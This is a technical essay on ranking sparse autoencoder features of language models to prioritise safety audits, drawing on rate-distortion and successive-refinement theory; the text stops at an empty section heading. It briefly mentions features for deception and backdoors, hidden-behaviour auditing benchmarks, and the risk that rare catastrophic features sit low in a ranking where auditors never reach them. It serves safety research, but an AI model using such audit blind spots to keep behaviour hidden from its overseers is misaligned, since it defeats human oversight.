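# Ordering a Model's Internal Features by Importance to Prioritize Safety Audits

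## Why auditors need an order for inspecting a model's features

Ordering a language model's internal features by importance is a proposed way to decide which parts of the model a safety audit should examine first. A safety audit investigates whether an AI system has dangerous or unwanted behaviours, including ones that ordinary testing does not reveal. Auditors can write prompts and study the answers. They can also use interpretability methods to examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The most popular interpretability tool splits those numbers into thousands or millions of features, each of which ideally represents a single concept. Auditors don't have time to study millions of features closely, so they have to choose where to start.

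### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a long list of numbers, called the activation, for each token. Each activation in Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, has 5,120 numbers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's technical report on a set of interpretability tools for the Qwen models.

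*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains that neurons, the positions in the list, tend to encode many concepts at once. According to the superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation for this, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited damage because any one piece of text involves only a few concepts.

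In a toy experiment, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 synthetic concepts into a layer of 8 numbers and then recover them. Each concept was absent 95% of the time, and the training loss gave each one slightly less weight than the one before. The network packed 22 concepts into the 8 numbers and dropped the 10 with the lowest weights entirely, although nothing in the code specified which to drop.

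Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model must represent three concepts. Legal text pushes the activation along the direction (1, 0), French along (0, 1) and recipes along (0.6, 0.8). The first number rises for both legal text and recipes, so nobody can tell from that number alone which of the two is present.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths f, one per feature. Its decoder then adds up the feature directions in proportion to those strengths, which gives a reconstruction x̂:

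f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and x̂, small while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The columns of D are the feature directions. Some SAEs get the zeros by adding a penalty on the strengths to the training loss. Others use the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. The full set of learned features, called the SAE's dictionary, must have more directions than the activation has numbers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there would otherwise be too few directions to give every concept its own.

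Suppose an SAE that has learned the three directions above receives the activation (3.1, 3.9). For simplicity, suppose also that the encoder uses the same three directions, that b and c are zero, and that k is 1. Multiplying the activation by each direction gives strengths of 3.1 for legal text, 3.9 for French and 4.98 for recipes. TopK keeps only the 4.98. The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.988, 3.984), with a squared error of about 0.02, compared with 24.8 if every strength were zero. The recipe feature alone therefore describes the activation almost completely.

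The same procedure works on production models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others concerned deception, power-seeking, backdoors in code and the making of bioweapons. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is good, but even an audit that covered every feature would miss whatever is in the remainder.

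Auditors have simpler tools than SAEs for some jobs. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting a concept, or at pushing a model towards one, when the researcher had named the concept beforehand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research after seeing such results. But auditors often cannot name the concept beforehand, because they are worried about behaviour that nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for that situation, since an SAE's dictionary lists concepts without anyone having to name them first, although the length of the list is a problem.

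### The cost of reading a dictionary

Google DeepMind went on to publish a very large set of dictionaries in December 2025, presented as a resource for studying jailbreaks and gaps between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the set, which covers five sizes of the open model Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at three sites: the output of the attention step, the output of the MLP step (the other main computation in a layer) and the residual stream, the running total to which both steps add. Widths at every layer are about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and the residual-stream dictionaries at four layers of each model go up to about one million. At the 262,000 width, the three sites of a single layer hold nearly 800,000 features in total. The Qwen dictionaries cover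 one site per layer, but the 64 dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B have about 82,000 features each, or 5.2 million in all.

A reviewer might need five minutes per feature to read some texts on which it fires, form a view of what it represents, and perhaps try switching it off. At that rate, one reviewer could inspect 24,000 features in a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Features to inspect | Hours | Working years |
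|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (a small dictionary) | 1,365 | 0.7 |
| 262,144 (a common large width) | 21,845 | 11 |
| 1,048,576 (the widest in Gemma Scope 2) | 87,381 | 44 |
| 5,242,880 (Qwen3.5-27B, all layers, one site) | 436,907 | 218 |

Five minutes per feature may be too high an estimate. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed three experts as they checked the features of a 16,384-feature dictionary in a purpose-built interface. They averaged between 0.47 and 1.08 minutes per judgement, depending on the person and the stage of the work. They were deciding whether two features arbitrarily split one concept, whether an existing description fitted a feature and, if not, what had gone wrong. Deciding whether a feature could be dangerous presumably takes longer, but even at one minute per feature, the million-feature dictionary would need about 17,500 hours. At the $70 an hour that Kim and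 colleagues paid, that would cost $1.2 million for one site at one layer of one model.

### What automatic labels save

Researchers responded to these numbers by having language models describe the features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), an explainer model reads 40 short texts that activate a feature and writes a phrase that covers them. A second model then tries to use the phrase to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, and its success rate is the label's score. By the paper's estimate, labelling a million features costs $200. An auditor can now search a dictionary of features by keyword without anyone having to write the descriptions by hand.

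Some of the labels are wrong, though, in ways that matter for a search. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature whose public label was about third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Scores catch only some of these errors. When Kim and colleagues used only scores to decide which labels to trust, 58% of the features that fired on no coherent pattern passed as well explained. They measured this against a reference set of 233 features that one author had adjudicated with help from a language model. Three experts also judged features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the whole dictionary. By this method, only 45% to 51% of features were well explained.

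A label can also accurately describe when a feature fires but be useless for predicting how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Such mismatches seem to be common. In a sample of 250 features in *From Input to Output* (2026), the initial labels scored 83.3% on predicting inputs and 32.5% on predicting effects on output, and only 20 labels passed both tests. An AI agent that repeatedly tested and rewrote the labels raised the number that passed to 200. Labels are therefore improving quickly, and agents can plausibly take over much of the reviewers' work described in the table above.

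That shifts the limit from human hours to computation, but auditors still have to choose which features to inspect. Running repeated experiments on one feature takes far more resources than writing a one-line label, and so does having a person check the agent's conclusion. Even skimming a million finished labels at five seconds each would take a person about 1,400 hours. A language model could skim them instead, but the whole audit would then depend on the labels.

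### Three meanings of importance

Inspecting the most important features first requires a way to compute importance, and this literature uses that word for at least three different quantities.

One way to rank features is by how much they help reconstruct the model's activations. A convenient measure of this is a feature's energy, which is how often it fires multiplied by its mean squared strength when it does. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) sorted a dictionary of features by energy and by firing frequency alone, and kept only the top features from each list. Sorting by energy gave better reconstruction at every cut-off they tried.

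Another quantity is the feature's average effect on outputs. The researcher sets the feature to zero (an ablation), measures how much the model's next-token predictions change, and averages over all tokens, including those where the feature was inactive. This usually correlates with the first quantity, but the two can differ because reconstruction error treats every direction in the activation as equally important, while the model's later layers may depend heavily on some and hardly on others. Peter and Søgaard found a correlation of about 0.8 between reconstruction quality and how well the model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the original. That figure is for whole reconstructions, and the correlation for single features could be weaker. To address the gap, McDougall and colleagues gave some of their dictionaries a final round of training that also penalises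 changes in the model's predictions.

The third is possible harm, meaning how bad the behaviour is that a feature promotes and how strongly the feature promotes it when it fires. This can't be calculated from activations alone, because somebody has to judge what counts as bad. *SAFER* (2025) uses a simple version of this judgement for a reward model, which scores answers during another model's training. It picks out the features whose strength differs most between preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset, asks GPT-4o to rate each one's relevance to safety, and keeps those rated 5, the top score. Relevance is a weak proxy for harm because, as Templeton and colleagues warn, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a feature about deception may represent only knowledge about lies.

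A feature that fires on punctuation can be among the most important in the model by the first two measures, yet an auditor looking for deception or sabotage can skip it. If it is active on one token in ten, with a mean squared strength of 4 when active, its energy is 0.4, which ranks it near the top of most dictionaries. Removing it would probably disturb the model's predictions in every paragraph it writes.

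### The proposal

Auditors have reason to inspect features in order of importance because features differ so much in importance. Peter and Søgaard measured energy in three dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features for the small model Gemma-2-2B. They found that energy falls with rank roughly as a power law, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27. If the power law were exact, the first 1,000 of 65,536 features would hold between 68% and 91% of the total energy. The real curve fits a power law only in its middle range and drops faster in the tail, so the last features hold even less energy. At five minutes per feature, one reviewer would need 83 hours, or about two working weeks, to inspect the first 1,000 features, compared with 5,461 hours for the whole dictionary.

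Suppose an SAE learned its features in coarse-to-fine order, as Matryoshka and ordered SAEs attempt to do, and that for any k, the first k features described the activations about as well as k features can. Suppose also that a good description of the activations is a good description of the behaviour that depends on them. A short list of the first features would then cover most of what the model ordinarily does, and an auditor working down from the top would spend each further hour adding detail to a picture already complete in outline. Audits usually end when the budget runs out or the release date arrives, before the work is finished, but an auditor using this order could stop at any point and still have used the time well. With an arbitrary order, an auditor who has inspected 1,000 features has seen a random 1.5% of the dictionary and may have missed most of the important ones. In information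 theory, a description that can grow in stages without waste is called successive refinement, and the conditions under which it exists are known.

The main worry is that a feature behind rare but catastrophic behaviour may contribute so little to average reconstruction or output that it ranks near the end of the order, and auditors never reach it.

No published experiment seems to test the whole proposal. Such a test would train an ordered dictionary on a model with a known hidden fault, have auditors work down the list, and count how many features they inspect before finding the fault, compared with other orders. Related work has other purposes. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) uses successive refinement to compress language models' weights, and *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) applies the underlying theory to SAEs but does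 not propose an order of inspection. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train for a strict order so that separate training runs agree on their features. Peter and Søgaard wanted to produce SAEs of several sizes with the effort of training one. Kim and colleagues do rank features for human review, but they prioritize those whose label diagnosis is least certain.

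Auditing tools already rank features by simpler means. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours. One of its tools runs the suspect model on 50 fixed prompts, keeps the 50 most strongly active features at each token, and has a language model discard those whose labels look merely syntactic, which would include the punctuation feature.

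## Successive-refinement theory: when a coarse description can be improved without waste

Information theorists have studied successive refinement since the 1970s for data such as images and speech. They know exactly when a short description of a data source can be extended into a longer one without waste, and they have bounds on the loss when it can't. They have also shown what determines the order in which details are added, and this matters more to an auditor.

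### How many bits an approximation needs

Claude Shannon founded rate-distortion theory to work out how few bits a sender needs when the receiver can tolerate some error. A source produces random values one after another. An encoder turns each block of n values into nR bits, and a decoder turns the bits into n approximate values. R is the rate, in bits per value. The distortion D is the average error, under whatever measure of error the user has chosen. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which any encoder and decoder can keep the average error at or below D, if there is no limit on the length of the blocks. Shannon proved that

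R(D) = min I(X; X̂)

where the minimum runs over all random rules for producing an approximation X̂ from X with an average error of at most D. The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the number of bits by which learning X̂ reduces uncertainty about X.

For a Gaussian source, whose values follow a bell curve, and for squared error, the minimum has a simple form:

R(D) = ½ log2(σ²/D)

Here σ² is the variance, and the formula holds for D up to σ². With a variance of 1, a receiver who gets no bits can only guess the average and has an error of 1. One bit per value reduces the error to 1/4, a second to 1/16 and a third to 1/64.

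Suppose the sender transmits one bit per value without knowing whether there will be time for more. The receiver's remaining error is itself Gaussian, with a variance of 1/4. If the sender then uses another bit per value to describe that error, its variance falls by a factor of four again, to 1/16. The two stages use two bits per value, and R(1/16) is also two bits, so a sender who had planned for two bits from the start would have done no better.

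*Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) describes a code that does this. The sender and receiver share a list of coarse vectors and a list of corrections. The encoder finds the coarse vector nearest to the block, then the correction that brings their sum nearest to the block. For a block of 20 values at one bit per value in each stage, the encoder makes about 2 million comparisons, while a single-stage encoder would have to search about a trillion vectors.

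The long blocks are essential. If the sender describes a single Gaussian value, the best one-bit description is its sign. The receiver then guesses 0.80 or −0.80, and the average error is 0.363 instead of 0.25. The best two-bit description cuts each half of the line in two, at about 0.98 and −0.98, so it refines the one-bit description. The best three-bit description cuts the line into eight intervals, but the boundaries nearest to those cuts are at about 1.05 and −1.05. A sender who has already given the best two-bit description therefore can't reach the best three-bit description by adding a bit. Coding many values together solves this problem for Gaussian sources, but not for some other sources, even with unlimited block lengths.

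### The Markov condition

Equitz and Cover call a source successively refinable, for a given measure of error, if the following holds for every coarse target D1 and finer target D2. Some two-stage code spends R(D1) bits per value on its first stage and R(D2) in total, and it meets both targets. They proved that this is possible exactly when the best coarse description X̂1 and the best fine description X̂2 can form a Markov chain:

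X → X̂2 → X̂1

In words, someone who has the fine description learns nothing more about X from the coarse one.

The reason is a matter of accounting. After both stages the receiver holds both descriptions, and together they carry

I(X; X̂1, X̂2) = I(X; X̂2) + I(X; X̂1 | X̂2)

bits of information about X. Since X̂2 meets the target D2, I(X; X̂2) is at least R(D2). The quantity I(X; X̂1 | X̂2) is whatever the coarse description reveals about X that the fine one leaves out. The sender paid for those bits in the first stage, and the best fine reconstruction has no use for them. The total can equal R(D2) only if there are no such bits.

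Koshelev had posed the same problem in 1978 under the name "divisibility". According to Tuncel and Rose's *Additive Successive Refinement* (2003), Koshelev showed that the Markov chain is sufficient, and Equitz and Cover showed that it is also necessary.

Equitz and Cover give an example of a source that can't be refined without waste. It emits 1, 2 or 3, and the error is the absolute difference between the symbol and the guess. The symbol 2 is rare, with a probability p below about 17%, and 1 and 3 are equally likely. At some coarse targets the best code uses all three symbols as guesses, because a guess of 2 is never wrong by more than 1, whereas at some finer targets it guesses only 1 or 3. Whichever of those two it guesses, the chance that the true symbol was 2 is still p, so the fine description contains no information about whether the rare symbol occurred. The coarse description does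 contain some, since a guess of 2 makes a true 2 more likely, and those bits are wasted once the fine description arrives. The best short description of a source can therefore include something that the best longer one omits, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single ranking.

Rimoldi later worked out what is achievable for sources that fail the condition. In the form given by No, Ingber and Weissman (2015), in *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff*, a code can spend R1 bits on its first stage and R2 in total exactly when some pair of descriptions meets both error targets and satisfies

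I(X; X̂1) ≤ R1 and I(X; X̂1, X̂2) ≤ R2

The sender of an unrefinable source must therefore either make the first stage ideal and accept a total rate that is too high, make the first stage slightly worse so that the total rate is ideal, or split the loss between the two.

### Sources that pass and sources that fail

Besides the Gaussian source with squared error, Equitz and Cover proved that two other cases are successively refinable. One is any source with finitely many symbols under Hamming error, which measures the proportion of wrong symbols. The other is a Laplacian source, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, under absolute error. *Successive Refinement Under Strong-Sense Perfect Perception* (2026) adds the requirement that the reconstruction have the same statistics as the source, and finds that a biased coin under Hamming error is still refinable.

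Every source with finitely many symbols is also refinable under logarithmic loss, the measure that developers use to train language models to predict tokens. The decoder gives a probability q(x) for each possible symbol instead of a single guess, and its loss is log 1/q(x) for the symbol x that occurred. As No and Weissman (2017), in *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression*, explain, the rate-distortion function is then a straight line:

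R(D) = H(X) − D

H(X) is the entropy, the number of bits per symbol needed for a perfect description. Each bit the sender spends removes one bit of loss, whatever it describes. The sender can be optimal at every point by spelling out the first 30% of the symbols exactly, leaving the receiver to predict the rest from their overall frequencies, and spelling out another 30% later. No and Weissman also proved that no bits are wasted when only the first stage uses logarithmic loss, whatever measure of error the second stage uses.

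That flexibility makes logarithmic loss on the whole source useless for setting priorities. Because all informative bits are equally good under this measure, a source can be perfectly refinable without having to be refined in any particular order, and an auditor using the measure would have no reason to look at one feature before another.

A small change to the Gaussian source can make it non-refinable. *Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures* (Chow and Berger, 1997) shows that refinability fails under squared error for a source that draws each value from one of two bell curves with the same width, centred at −μ and μ.

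### Where sparse activations fit

A feature is inactive on most tokens, so its closest textbook model is the Bernoulli-Gaussian source, which emits zero with probability 1 − p and a Gaussian value with probability p. *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences* (Chang, 2009) derives upper and lower bounds on this source's rate-distortion function. The upper bound comes from a code that first marks which values are non-zero and then describes them.

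Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p = 1% of tokens, and the receiver must recover its strength on those tokens with a squared error of 1/256 of the variance. By the Gaussian formula, each strength takes 4 bits, or 0.04 bits per token on average. Marking where the feature fires takes 0.081 bits per token, about twice as much. Most of this is unavoidable, because Chang's lower bound for small errors includes p log2(1/p) bits per token for the locations, or 0.066 bits.

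Real SAE codes have a similar make-up. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses 7 bits for the strength of each active feature, plus log2 of the dictionary size to identify it, which is 16 bits for a dictionary of 65,536 features. For an SAE on the small model GPT-2, the total is 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits to write out the activation's 768 numbers at 7 bits each. Most of the information in such a code identifies which features fire, while the Gaussian theorem is about describing values more and more precisely.

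None of these results settles whether a Bernoulli-Gaussian source is refinable. Like Chow and Berger's source, it is a mixture, but its two parts have the same centre and different widths, so their proof doesn't cover it. A common way to prove refinability under squared error is to show that Shannon's lower bound on the rate is exact. Chang points out that this bound doesn't apply here, because the spike at zero makes the source's differential entropy (the version of entropy for continuous values) negative infinity. The best-known positive result, for Gaussian sources, therefore doesn't show that sparse features are refinable.

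Sums raise a further difficulty. In the sum that an SAE's decoder computes, the direction a feature contributes does not depend on which other features are active. Tuncel and Rose studied refinement under a similar restriction, where the second stage must add a correction that depends only on its own bits. For a Gaussian source, the restriction causes no loss. They also studied a source that emits 0 or 1, with squared error and guesses that can be any real number. This source is refinable at every pair of targets, but the best refinement is never additive.

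For example, suppose the best coarse guesses are 0.3 and 0.7 and the best fine guesses are 0.1 and 0.9. A receiver at 0.3 needs corrections of −0.2 and 0.6, but a receiver at 0.7 needs −0.6 and 0.2, so no single pair of corrections works for both. Tuncel and Rose's result concerns bits for a single source, so it doesn't give the size of the loss for a whole dictionary. Still, features that switch on and off are much more like this source than like the Gaussian one.

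### How much an imperfect order wastes

If sparse activations turn out not to be refinable, the loss might still be small. Lastras and Berger (2001), in *All sources are nearly successively refinable*, proved that for any source of independent values under squared error, some two-stage code exceeds the ideal rate by at most half a bit per value at each stage. If the first stage must be ideal, the second exceeds its ideal rate by at most one bit per value. When the second stage's error target is very small, that stage can get arbitrarily close to its ideal rate while the first still exceeds its own by at most half a bit per value.

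Half a bit matters little for a recording that uses 16 bits per sample, but sparse features need far fewer bits. The feature in the example above takes about 0.12 bits per token in total, so a guarantee of wasting at most half a bit is useless. The GPT-2 code uses 1.8 bits per number in the activation. If the bound applied to each of the 768 numbers separately, it would allow 384 wasted bits per token, over a quarter of the total. The real loss could be much smaller than these worst cases, but Lastras and Berger's theorem doesn't guarantee that.

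Sorting the features of a finished SAE by energy, as Peter and Søgaard did, resembles a different problem, that of shortening a code that was not designed for it. Cohen, Draper and colleagues (2003) call this "bit stealing". They found that, under squared error, the lack of planning adds at most a further half bit compared with successive refinement. Their result requires a finite differential entropy, which the spike at zero rules out, so it doesn't apply directly here either.

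### The error measure sets the order

Refinability is about whether an order wastes anything. Which details come first is a separate matter, and it depends on the measure of error.

If an activation has four independent Gaussian components with variances of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.01, and the error is the sum of their squared errors, the best way to divide the bits is reverse water-filling. This method sets a level θ. Each component with a variance above θ gets ½ log2(variance/θ) bits, which reduces its error to θ, and the others get none. Lowering θ adds components to the description in order of decreasing variance.

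As θ falls from 4 to 1, only the component with variance 4 gets any bits, and it gets one. As θ falls further to 0.25, that component and the one with variance 1 get one more bit each. As θ falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the three largest components get 2.32 more bits each. The description has then used 9.97 bits in total, none of them on the component with variance 0.01.

Now suppose that this smallest component is the only sign of a dangerous behaviour, so we multiply its squared error by 1,000. Its weighted variance is then 10, the largest of the four. The first 0.66 bits are all used to describe it, and the component with variance 4 receives bits only after that.

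| Error measure | Level θ | Bits to variance 4 | Bits to variance 1 | Bits to variance 0.25 | Bits to variance 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Plain | 0.01 | 4.32 | 3.32 | 2.32 | 0 | 9.97 |
| Weighted | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Weighted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.66 | 2.66 |
| Weighted | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.66 | 5.66 |

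Neither order wastes bits, because multiplying a Gaussian component by a constant leaves it Gaussian. Each order gives the lowest possible error at every description length under its own measure but does poorly under the other. After three bits, the plain order reduces the plain error from 5.26 to 0.76, while the weighted order reduces it only to 1.96. The weighted error starts at 15.25, and three bits reduce it to 10.75 with the plain order and 2.8 with the weighted order. Since the source is the same in both cases, the difference in order comes from the error measure.

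For features, energy plays roughly the role that variance plays here. Training an SAE to minimise plain reconstruction error favours features with high energy, whatever they stand for. A weighted measure could put a rare feature first, but choosing the weights is a separate problem.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups the learned features of vision models into small blocks and uses water-filling to choose the block size. It measures how often each block fires and how much its code varies when it does, then calculates how many bits the code needs at a chosen level of error. Blocks of about three dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. The same calculation could produce a ranking if the errors were weighted.

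Changing the priorities partway through a description can require extra bits even when the source is Gaussian. In *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*, Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues studied two correlated Gaussian numbers, each with its own error target. When the targets are so loose that the best description amounts to one number shared between the two, refinement to another such pair of targets needs no extra bits only if the reductions in the two errors keep the same ratio. In other cases the total rate can exceed the ideal by up to 0.161 bits. The excess can reach 0.5 bits if the first stage has a target only for one number and the second stage only for the other.

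### Codes ordered by captions and tasks

Two papers from October 2026 present codes ordered by something other than reconstruction. Both use image data, but the mathematics does not require images.

In *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, Gong and Gong (2026) let the measure of error change between stages, which they call a distortion schedule. The early stages of their code must determine a caption of the image, first a short one, then longer ones, and the last stage must reproduce the pixels. Each stage's rate can then be compared with the ideal for that stage.

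An ordinary code can provably fail completely at captions. The proof uses a source with two independent Gaussian components, one with a much larger variance than the other, and a caption that states whether the lower-variance component is positive. Reverse water-filling gives all the early bits to the higher-variance component, so if the variances are far enough apart, the first half of a code that is optimal for pixels at every stage contains no information about the caption. On real images, the failure was only partial. At a quarter of its full length, a code ordered by reconstruction held 0.68 nats of caption information per caption token (a nat is 1.44 bits), while a code trained to put captions first held 1.97. The captions-first code lost 2.8 decibels of image quality at that length and 0.1 decibels at full length.

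Moving from a short caption to a longer one wastes nothing exactly when each shorter caption is a function of the next longer one, which is the Markov condition again. If someone writes the short caption separately, it may mention a detail that the long caption leaves out, and the code must still include that detail. In Gong and Gong's experiments, writing the captions separately raised the estimated waste from 0.12 to 0.83 nats per token. Feature labels could follow the same rule, with a broad label such as "deception" summarising narrower ones such as "false claims about test results".

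Gong and Gong also bound the cost of putting a caption T first. If X̂ is the best ordinary reconstruction with error D, the extra rate needed to reach the same error while also determining T is at most

H(T | X̂)

which is the uncertainty about T that remains after seeing X̂. This can't be larger than H(T), the entropy of T itself, so rare events are cheap to put first. Suppose T is a flag that marks a dangerous condition on one token in 1,000 and can be computed from the activation. Its entropy is 0.011 bits per token. A thousand such flags would add at most 11.4 bits per token, less than 1% of the 1,405 bits in the GPT-2 code. In terms of bits, then, an order that begins with rare dangers need cost the overall description almost nothing. The difficulty is that somebody has to specify the flags in advance, which auditors often can't do.

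Liao and Bega (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Ordered Autoencoding for Successive Refinement in Progressive Communication*, order a code by information about a task. Their system at Nokia Bell Labs turns an image into a sequence of K components, z1 to zK, and trains every prefix of the sequence to predict the image's label y. The loss for a prefix of length k is the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading it. That equals H(y) minus the information that each of the first k components adds to the ones before it. When training sums the losses over all prefixes, component i appears in K − i + 1 of them. Minimising the sum is therefore the same as maximising

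Σ (K − i + 1) I(y; zi | z1, …, zi−1)

Information in the first component counts K times and information in the last counts once, so training rewards putting the most useful information early.

Liao and Bega then prove that in an optimal code each component adds no more information about the label than the one before it. The proof assumes that a component contributes the same amount wherever it appears in the sequence. The result depends mostly on this assumption, since sorting fixed contributions from largest to smallest is plainly the best use of decreasing weights. The assumption would fail for features that overlap. For example, if two features both indicate French text, whichever comes second adds little information.

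Their experiments are stronger evidence that the choice of measure matters. A classifier scored 77.5% on the original images of a standard dataset but 18.9% on good-quality reconstructions. Some of the drop may have occurred because compressed images differ from those the classifier was trained on. The task-ordered code reached over 96% of the best possible accuracy with 324 bits per image, and over 94% with 70% of its components. An auditor would use a judgement about harm in place of the label.

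### Bits and features

The theory measures the length of a description in bits, but an auditor spends time reading features. An order that works well for keeping the description short may therefore work badly for reducing the auditor's reading time.

In rate-distortion theory, the sender and receiver agree on a codebook in advance, and the rate includes only the length of the messages, however large the codebook is. An SAE's dictionary is its codebook, and most of an auditor's work is learning what its entries mean. A dictionary of a million features can therefore describe activations very efficiently and still take decades to inspect.

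Papers that apply rate-distortion ideas to SAEs replace bits with other quantities. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the feature strengths as the rate. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* uses the average number of active features per token. Equitz and Cover's theorem is about rates in bits, so it doesn't transfer to either measure, and neither measure is the number of features an auditor has to read.

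A toy model in the second of these papers, by Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, shows the difference. Concepts have perpendicular directions and are either on or off, and each SAE feature matches exactly one concept. The rate and the error always add up to the average number of concepts present. Suppose three concepts occur on 50%, 10% and 1% of tokens. A dictionary with only the most common one has a rate of 0.5 and an error of 0.11. A dictionary with only the rarest has a rate of 0.01 and an error of 0.6. Both add up to 0.61, so by active features per token neither is more efficient. But an auditor who can read only one feature and cares only about reconstruction should read the most common one. In this model the best dictionary of any size consists of the most common concepts, so a perfect order exists if each feature has to match one concept.

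Shannon's theorems assume blocks of unlimited length, as Zhou and Motani (2023) stress in *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding*, while an auditor looks at one activation at a time. This matters less than it may seem, because an activation contains thousands of numbers. For a block of 5,120 Gaussian values, the formula in the paper by No and colleagues gives a rate about 0.03 bits per number above Shannon's limit, if the code may miss its error target 1% of the time. Splitting the description into two stages doesn't increase this excess, to the precision of the formula. The numbers in a real activation are neither independent nor Gaussian, so this is only a rough indication.

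Dictionary size is a much bigger gap between the theory and SAEs. *Sparse Linear Representation* (2009) proves that a Gaussian source can be refined one dictionary entry at a time, much like reading down a list of features. At each step the encoder picks one entry, subtracts it and describes what remains. But the proof requires a dictionary that grows exponentially with the length of the block. At one bit per number per step, an activation of 5,120 numbers would need more than 2^5120 entries, whereas the widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have 2^20.

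A perfect order of features may not exist for dictionaries of realistic size. Mencattini and colleagues show that when two concepts often occur together, an SAE with few features can lower its error by merging them into one. Suppose two concepts push the activation along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are present on half of the tokens, and each is present alone on a quarter. The best single feature points between them, along (1, 1), and leaves an average squared error of 0.25, while a feature for either concept alone would leave 0.75. The best pair of features is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves no error and doesn't include the merged feature. An auditor or a training method that starts with the merged feature and adds one more can't get the error below 0.125, because feature strengths can't be negative. In a case like this, nested training, which makes each of several prefixes reconstruct the activation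 on its own, must leave more error than necessary at one size or the other.

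## Training methods that put features in order, and what is proved about them

An ordinary SAE's features come in no particular order. Swapping feature 7 with feature 30,000, along with their encoder and decoder weights, leaves every reconstruction and the training loss unchanged. Nested training makes the order matter by adding up, in the loss, the errors the SAE would make with only its first few features, then with a few more, and so on up to the full dictionary. For linear models, researchers have proved that this gives an exact order. For sparse dictionaries, the proof published for ordered SAEs has gaps, and small examples show that training can favour an order different from the claimed one.

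### Nested dropout

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, trained autoencoders by repeatedly cutting off the end of the list of hidden units. At each training step, the method draws a length b at random, sets every unit after the b-th to zero, and adjusts the network to reconstruct the input from what is left. If p(b) is the probability of drawing b, K is the number of units and e_b is the average squared error with the first b units, training minimises

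Σ p(b) e_b

A small rearrangement shows how this creates an order. Let g_k = e_(k−1) − e_k be the amount by which unit k reduces the error left by the units before it. Let w_k = p(k) + p(k+1) + … + p(K) be the probability that unit k is switched on. Then

Σ p(b) e_b = e_0 − Σ w_k g_k

where e_0 is the error with no units at all. The weights w_k fall as k rises, so the loss is lowest when the largest reductions come first. Rippel and colleagues give the same formula in terms of information. If every length is equally likely, the weights are proportional to K − k + 1, as in Liao and Bega's task-ordered code.

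Neighbouring weights w_k and w_(k+1) differ by p(k). If training never draws length k, units k and k + 1 have equal weights, and swapping them does not change the loss. A strict order therefore requires every length to have a positive probability.

The loss weights early units most heavily because they appear in the most prefixes. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, write out the loss for three units with equal weights on the prefixes. The first unit's match with the input counts three times, the second's twice and the third's once. Each unit's training signal is the sum of the errors left over in all the prefixes that contain it. The first unit's sum includes the shortest prefix, which has the largest error. The first unit must therefore be useful both alone and in combination with the others, while the last only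 has to correct the errors that the others leave.

As a result, late units can get too little training. In one of Rippel and colleagues' experiments, each further unit was kept with probability 0.9 if the one before it was, so the 100th unit was active in about one training step in 34,000. Their remedy, unit sweeping, freezes each unit once it has settled and trains only the later ones. Drawing more lengths per batch also makes training less erratic. Liao and Bega point out that a single random length gives the right loss on average, and averaging over m lengths divides the variance of the estimate by m.

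### Exact results for linear models

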